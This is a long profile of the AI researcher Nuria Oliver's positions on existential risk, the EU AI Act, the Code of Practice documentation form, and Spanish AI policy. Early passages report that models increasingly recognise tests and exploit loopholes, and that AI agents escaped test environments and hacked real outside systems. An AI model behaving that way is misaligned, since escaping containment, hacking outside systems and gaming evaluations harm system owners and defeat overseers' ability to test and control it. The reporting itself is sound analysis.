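Nine months after her article, Oliver joined the expert panel of the International AI Safety Report and began advising Bengio, who had signed the pause letter and advised on its text. De Miguel wrote at the time that panel members would review drafts and promote the findings in their own countries.

Her membership does not show that she changed her mind, since someone can take a risk seriously enough to review the evidence and still think other problems are more urgent. In the 2026 edition, the panel "provided technical feedback only", and neither the panel nor the report endorses any policy. According to a disclaimer, the text does not necessarily represent the views of any contributor. The senior advisers range from Russell to Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist well known for his scepticism about AI catastrophe. Oliver evidently thought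 the work worthwhile, since her 2025 CV from Fundación Banco Sabadell still lists the post.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. The report, which uses evidence published before December 2025, concludes that current systems lack the capabilities for this but are improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. It also finds that models now more often recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release.

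The 2026 edition is also narrower than the first. It covers only risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and leaves out bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, all of which are on Oliver's 2023 list. The report is meant to complement other assessments, including one by a United Nations panel, so others may cover those topics. Still, Oliver advises the project, and this is the kind of shift in official attention that she had warned about. It is not clear whether she supported or opposed the change.

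There is no clear public sign that her view of existential risk has changed since 2023, though she gives many interviews and may have returned to the subject in one of them. Her 2025 essay for Telefónica's foundation still focuses on the power of technology companies and the social harms of AI, which suggests that her priorities, at least, have stayed the same.

In autumn 2025, the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Whether Oliver signed is unconfirmed. Some of her objections to the 2023 call no longer apply, because the ban has no six-month deadline and the requirement for public buy-in resembles her own demand that society should decide collectively. Her complaint about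 priorities still applies, and so does her complaint about vagueness, because someone would have to determine which systems count as superintelligent.

### Agents that got out of their tests

In 2023 Oliver asked whether humanity really faced an existential threat, but she never argued that the probability was low. She called a superhuman and uncontrolled AI "hypothetical" and turned to the harms she considered real. Calling a danger hypothetical is not enough reason to set it aside, because people often prepare for hypothetical dangers when the damage would be great enough. *Big bang, low bar* addresses this issue in reply to a *Nature* editorial that, like Oliver, called for less talk of doomsday and more of present risks.

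Part of her hypothesis has since become less speculative. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that AI agents, which carry out tasks on computers with little supervision, had escaped test environments and hacked real computer systems outside them, according to a December Reuters report on a Bloomberg story. These cases are evidence against the view that uncontrolled AI is pure speculation.

The disclosures are much weaker evidence about extinction. An agent that breaks out of a test has escaped control in one respect, and perhaps only for a time. The scenario that worries Bengio requires that nobody can regain control and that the AI does damage from which humanity could not recover. The disclosures do not establish that AI is capable of either, or how soon it might be.

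They are also hard to place in Oliver's division between present and existential risks. Hacking is a present harm, with identifiable victims and a company that should answer for it, but it results from the failure of control that she set aside as a distraction. Almost all the harms on her list come from building AI from other people's data and labour or from using it in society. An agent that escapes during testing can do damage before there is any product to regulate, so the audits of AI development that the institute asked for in 2023 would be more likely than product regulation to catch it in time.

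## Her views on the AI Act and on Spanish AI policy

Oliver wants the law to give society a say in how AI develops. She called for regulation in her 2023 reply to the pause letter, arguing that technology should adapt to people. In March 2024, two days after the European Parliament approved the AI Act, Oliver (2024) asked in *Digital natives aren't born, they are made*, an El País article about education, how people can decide together what technology they want if they don't know what they are talking about. The article does not discuss the Act, but it implies a limit to what the Act can do, since a right to an explanation is of little use to someone who cannot follow the explanation.

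She gave several interviews about the law that year. ELLIS Alicante's list of press coverage includes a Telecinco item from the day of the vote, with a headline that links her to respect for fundamental rights. It also includes an elEconomista item from that July, with a headline that attributes to her the view that AI has moved from technology into politics. Headlines are weak evidence of her exact words, but these are consistent with her signed articles.

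### Whether regulation holds back innovation

The Centre for European Reform, a think tank, called the AI Act the first big test of the EU's promise to regulate better. It cited critical reports by the former Italian prime ministers Enrico Letta and Mario Draghi, and quoted Draghi's line that "we are killing our companies". Carme Artigas, who negotiated the Act for EU governments as Spain's AI minister, called it an "absolute lie" that the Act is killing innovation, according to *EU is 'losing the narrative battle' over AI Act* (Science|Business, 2024).

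Oliver bases her own answer on her distinction between technical development and progress. A hiring program that rejects qualified women may be new and efficient, but she would not call it progress, so society loses little if a law keeps it off the market. This argument works only for harmful products. A start-up with a harmless one still has to pay lawyers to find out which rules apply, and may decide to launch in the United States first.

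The timing supports her side more. When Draghi and Letta published their reports in 2024, none of the Act's obligations applied yet; the first bans took effect in February 2025. So the Act cannot explain why Europe was already behind, although the prospect of it may have deterred some investors. Apple and Meta held back AI features from Europe in 2024, but they blamed competition and data protection law.

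Spain's digital minister, Óscar López, made a bolder claim in June 2026, saying that regulating AI makes the country more competitive (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, 2026). In October, the government's international advisory council on AI also backed regulation, according to Público's *Expertos internacionales respaldan la regulación de la IA frente a los tecno-oligarcas* (2026). Neither statement is evidence about investment. Oliver's argument doesn't depend on the minister's claim, because protecting people from discrimination could be worth some lost growth.

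### Talent, computing power and dependence on American companies

When Oliver discusses Europe's position, she emphasizes researchers more than rules. In an article for El País, Handelsblatt and Les Echos, she, ELLIS president Bernhard Schölkopf and Yann LeCun, then at Meta, argued that investing in AI takes more than infrastructure. ELLIS's *Ursula von der Leyen and Bernhard Schoelkopf at the AI Summit* cites the article in a response to InvestAI, the 200-billion-euro plan that the European Commission's president announced in Paris in February 2025. Oliver accepts the article's argument, but since she signed it with two others, she may not have chosen the wording.

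Euronews (2026) reported that Europe has about 30 percent more AI talent per head than the United States, and nearly three times as much as China, but loses many of its senior specialists. This supports the emphasis on keeping people, since Europe seems to have more trouble retaining researchers than training them.

Oliver made this case at a science policy forum in Brussels on 29 June 2026, organised by the European Research Council and the German science academy Leopoldina. Letta opened the session, and the forum's title referred to his proposed "fifth freedom", which would let research and knowledge move across the EU as freely as goods, services, capital and people do. According to ELLIS Alicante's *Nuria Oliver brings ELLIS Europe’s vision of scientific excellence*, Oliver presented the ELLIS network as a way to attract and keep outstanding researchers and to build a competitive research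 system with several centres. The article paraphrases her and doesn't include a proposed budget or any cuts to fund it.

The first four doctoral students at Oliver's own institute, ELLIS Alicante, graduated in 2025, and the institute reports that two stayed as postdoctoral researchers. Oliver has also named a reason for people to leave the field that a bigger research budget would not remove. El País headlined a July 2024 video interview with her statement that "we must combat" the technology sector's "tremendously misogynistic and sexist culture".

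Computing power still matters. In its roadmap for large models, ELLIS argued that Europe has an outstanding open-source community but too few powerful computers, and that developers could not split the training of a modern model between distant sites. Splitting training this way has since become slightly more feasible. In late 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a 10-billion-parameter model on machines spread over three continents, though the model was far smaller than the leading ones of the time.

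Oliver's foundation also works on open European models through ELLIOT, a project that started in July 2025. ELLIS Alicante (2025) presented it as support for "Sovereign AI", meaning AI that Europe can build and run without depending on foreign companies. ELLIOT has 28 million euros to share among 34 organisations over four years, an average of about 206,000 euros a year each. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that training GPT-4 alone cost more than 100 million dollars. With its budget, ELLIOT can produce useful tools and trained researchers but is unlikely to produce a rival to the best American models.

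Oliver gave a talk to the Club of Rome in May 2025 on European sovereignty in AI research. That summer, her team relied partly on GPT-4o, a model from the American company OpenAI, in the critical-questions competition.

### The form that model providers fill in

In September 2024 the Commission appointed Oliver to co-chair Working Group 1 of the Code of Practice with Alexander Peukert, a German law professor. Her independence and expertise were key factors, according to ELLIS Alicante (2024). She was responsible for transparency, with the Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani as her vice-chair, while Peukert was responsible for copyright. Hundreds of companies, academics and campaign groups commented on three drafts. The Commission published the final version on 10 July 2025, after expecting it in April.

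The transparency chapter contains a single commitment, to document the model, and a standard form for doing so. Suppose a small company in Valencia trains a model that reads text and images and writes text. The model has 30 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and the company trains it on 9 trillion tokens, or fragments of words. A common rule of thumb multiplies the two figures by six:

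6 × (3 × 10^10) × (9 × 10^12) ≈ 1.6 × 10^24 calculations

The Commission generally treats a language-generating model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 calculations. The Valencian model exceeds that figure but is below the Act's threshold for systemic risk, so its maker needs to fill in the form but doesn't need to follow the Code's chapter on safety and security. The form's entries might look like this.

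| Entry | What the company writes | Authorities | Companies building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Name, release date, licence | Yes | Yes |
| Design | Type of network; text and images in, text out | Yes | Yes |
| Size | 30 billion parameters | Exact figure | A range |
| Use | Permitted uses; how to connect the model to other software | Yes | Yes |
| Origin of the data | Web pages, a licensed news archive, public datasets; how the company filtered them | Yes | Yes |
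| Details of the data | 9 trillion tokens; how the company chose them and checked for bias | Yes | No |
| Training | Main steps, and the reasons for the main choices | Yes | No |
| Resources | 1.6 × 10^24 calculations; about 1,100 megawatt-hours of electricity | Yes | No |

The company keeps the form up to date, stores old versions for ten years, and gives the Commission's AI Office only the entries it requests, whether for its own work or for a national authority's. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose. A firm that builds a loan assistant on the model receives the entries meant for such firms. It can ask for more information if it needs it to understand the model's limits or comply with the law, and the Valencian company normally has 14 days to answer.

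If the company released the model under a free and open-source licence and published its parameters, architecture and instructions for use, it would not need the form, but it would still need a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. Models with systemic risk are not exempt, and the Commission's guidelines also exclude models whose licences forbid commercial use or limit the number of users. Models from ELLIOT could qualify. Meta's Llama models, which many people call open, would not, because their licence limits the number of users.

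### What the public still cannot see

For a new model comparable to GPT-4, the form would give the authorities most of the technical details that OpenAI withheld in 2023. It would give them less information about what the model can do, which was the actual subject of Oliver's complaint. For the most capable models, the safety chapter partly fills that gap by requiring a report to the AI Office that includes evaluation results.

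The public gains much less. The Code only encourages companies to consider publishing the information in the form. The Commission's template for the public training summary requires a large company to list the top 10 percent of the internet domains it collected material from, ranked by amount of content. A novelist could learn that a company had copied a certain website, but not whether it had copied her book. The law also does not require a provider to publish how much electricity it used, although Oliver's 2023 list of harms included the carbon footprint of large models.

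Oliver's FATEN standard of transparency requires information that non-experts can check for themselves, so a form that mostly stays in a company's files falls far short of it. The form fits the accountability part of FATEN better, because an official can now ask a named company for a specific fact. Voluntary publication has meanwhile declined. Leading developers' average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Bommasani helped create, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025.

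### Objections to the Code

Companies objected that the Code required too much. Google signed it but warned that requirements exposing trade secrets could slow AI in Europe. The Act partly addresses these concerns by requiring the authorities to keep such information confidential, and other companies cannot see the most sensitive entries in Oliver's form.

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in applying the Act. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that there would be no pause or grace period. Mistral signed the Code despite having asked for the pause.

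A coalition of European and international organisations of authors, performers and publishers called the Code, the guidelines and the template together a missed opportunity to protect their work. The Commission held that the summary should be broad in scope but not technically detailed, to protect trade secrets. That balance is coherent, but a writer who wants to prove copying still has to do much of the same work as before.

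Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that model developers had privileged access to the drafting, including separate workshops with the chairs. The Commission had said it held these workshops because the Code was mainly addressed to the developers, and had promised minutes to the other participants. There is a practical case for asking companies whether they can fill in a form, but giving them more time than others to argue about its contents is harder to justify.

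The dispute closest to Oliver's 2023 article was about the safety chapter, for which other chairs were responsible. The first draft listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that providers had to assess. The third draft made assessing it optional, and members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested. In the final version, every provider of a model with systemic risk must assess four dangers: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Providers must also consider other risks, including those to fundamental rights, when they decide what else to assess. Oliver had listed manipulation as a present harm and had called dangers like loss of control hypothetical. Her view of the change is unclear.

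### Who refused, and what applies now

Meta refused to sign any of the Code in July 2025. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, calling other requirements harmful to innovation and the copyright rules an overreach. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed all three chapters. No large Chinese developer was on the Commission's first list of signatories.

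Refusing the Code doesn't exempt a company from the law. The obligations for new general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and xAI and Meta have to show by other means that they document their models. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce those obligations. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, order a provider to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

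Other parts of the Act are late. In November 2025, four months after ruling out a pause, the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses because the technical standards that companies need were not ready. The rules would apply by December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, migration and credit, and by August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. On the eve of the August 2026 deadline, De la Serna (2026) reported in *El reglamento europeo de IA llega a su aplicación general* that new transparency duties were starting, but protection against tools used in employment and migration would come later. One of the new duties is to tell people when they are talking to a machine, which Oliver had asked for in her 2024 interview.

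The delay leaves the form in force but postpones the rules that deal most directly with discrimination, one of the harms Oliver put first. A bank, for example, gets more time before its credit model has to meet the Act's requirements on training data and human oversight. The Commission also proposed ending companies' duty to make sure their staff understand AI and having governments encourage such training instead. That would fit poorly with the importance Oliver gives to education. It is unconfirmed whether she has commented on the delay or the simplification.

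### AESIA and Spanish policy

AESIA, based in A Coruña, is responsible for checking that companies and public bodies in Spain comply with the AI Act. It also publishes guidance and supports a testing programme in which developers try out the requirements for high-risk systems under supervision. A draft bill that the government approved in March 2025 would instead give oversight of credit scoring to the Bank of Spain, of many biometric systems to the data protection agency, and of systems that could affect elections to the electoral board.

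The AESIA board has more power over the agency than over the companies the agency inspects. Oliver, the only independent member among officials, can question a budget or a candidate for director but cannot block either alone. Her seat is useful because it gives her information and a chance to object, but it does not make the agency independent of the government.

Spain's national AI strategy of May 2024 set aside 1.5 billion euros for 2024 and 2025. Its projects included more computing power and a family of public language models in Spanish and the country's other official languages. Oliver's foundation takes part in national research and language technology programmes, including a university chair funded under the 2020 strategy. Her view of the 2024 strategy as a whole is not clear. She comes closest to judging policy in the 2024 El País article, where she asks how society is preparing children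 to contribute to tomorrow's world and answers that "we really aren't". She wants schools to teach computational thinking alongside patience, empathy and the ability to cope with boredom, which more computers in classrooms would not achieve.

Her institute's accounts are more informative about public funding than her statements are. According to ELLIS Alicante, the Valencian government's 2024 budget provided 500,000 euros, a third of the yearly sum it had committed, and the 2025 budget provided even less. In her letters for both annual reports, Oliver thanks the Valencian government above all other sponsors and does not mention the shortfall. Her silence there is weak evidence of what she thinks, because an annual report is a poor place to criticise a sponsor. But research careers depend on steady funding, and her own institute would have been a good example of how unreliable it can be.

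### Whether her posts limit what she can say

The media appearances of Oliver's foundation rose between 2024 and 2025, while she was on the AESIA board and, for part of that time, drafting the Code. She also continued to criticise technology companies, most fully in her 2025 essay for Telefónica's foundation.

She has closer ties to the public bodies she might want to criticise. The Commission appointed her to the Code and funds ELLIOT and another European project, ELIAS, in which her foundation takes part. The Valencian government is the foundation's main sponsor. AESIA belongs to the ministry whose minister defends regulation in terms similar to hers. None of this shows that she has held back an opinion, and she favoured regulation before she had the AESIA or Code posts. Still, readers have reason to give her praise of these bodies less weight than her criticism.

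Her links with companies are harder to judge. Intel and the foundation of Banco Sabadell are among her institute's donors. A donor who gives 500,000 euros in the first year may take a seat on its board of trustees, but the highest category in the 2024 list of private donors is one level below that. According to her biography on the institute's website, she also advises numerous companies, which it does not name. Because she sits on the board of the agency that supervises companies' use of AI, a published list of the companies she advises would be more informative than a general assurance of independence.
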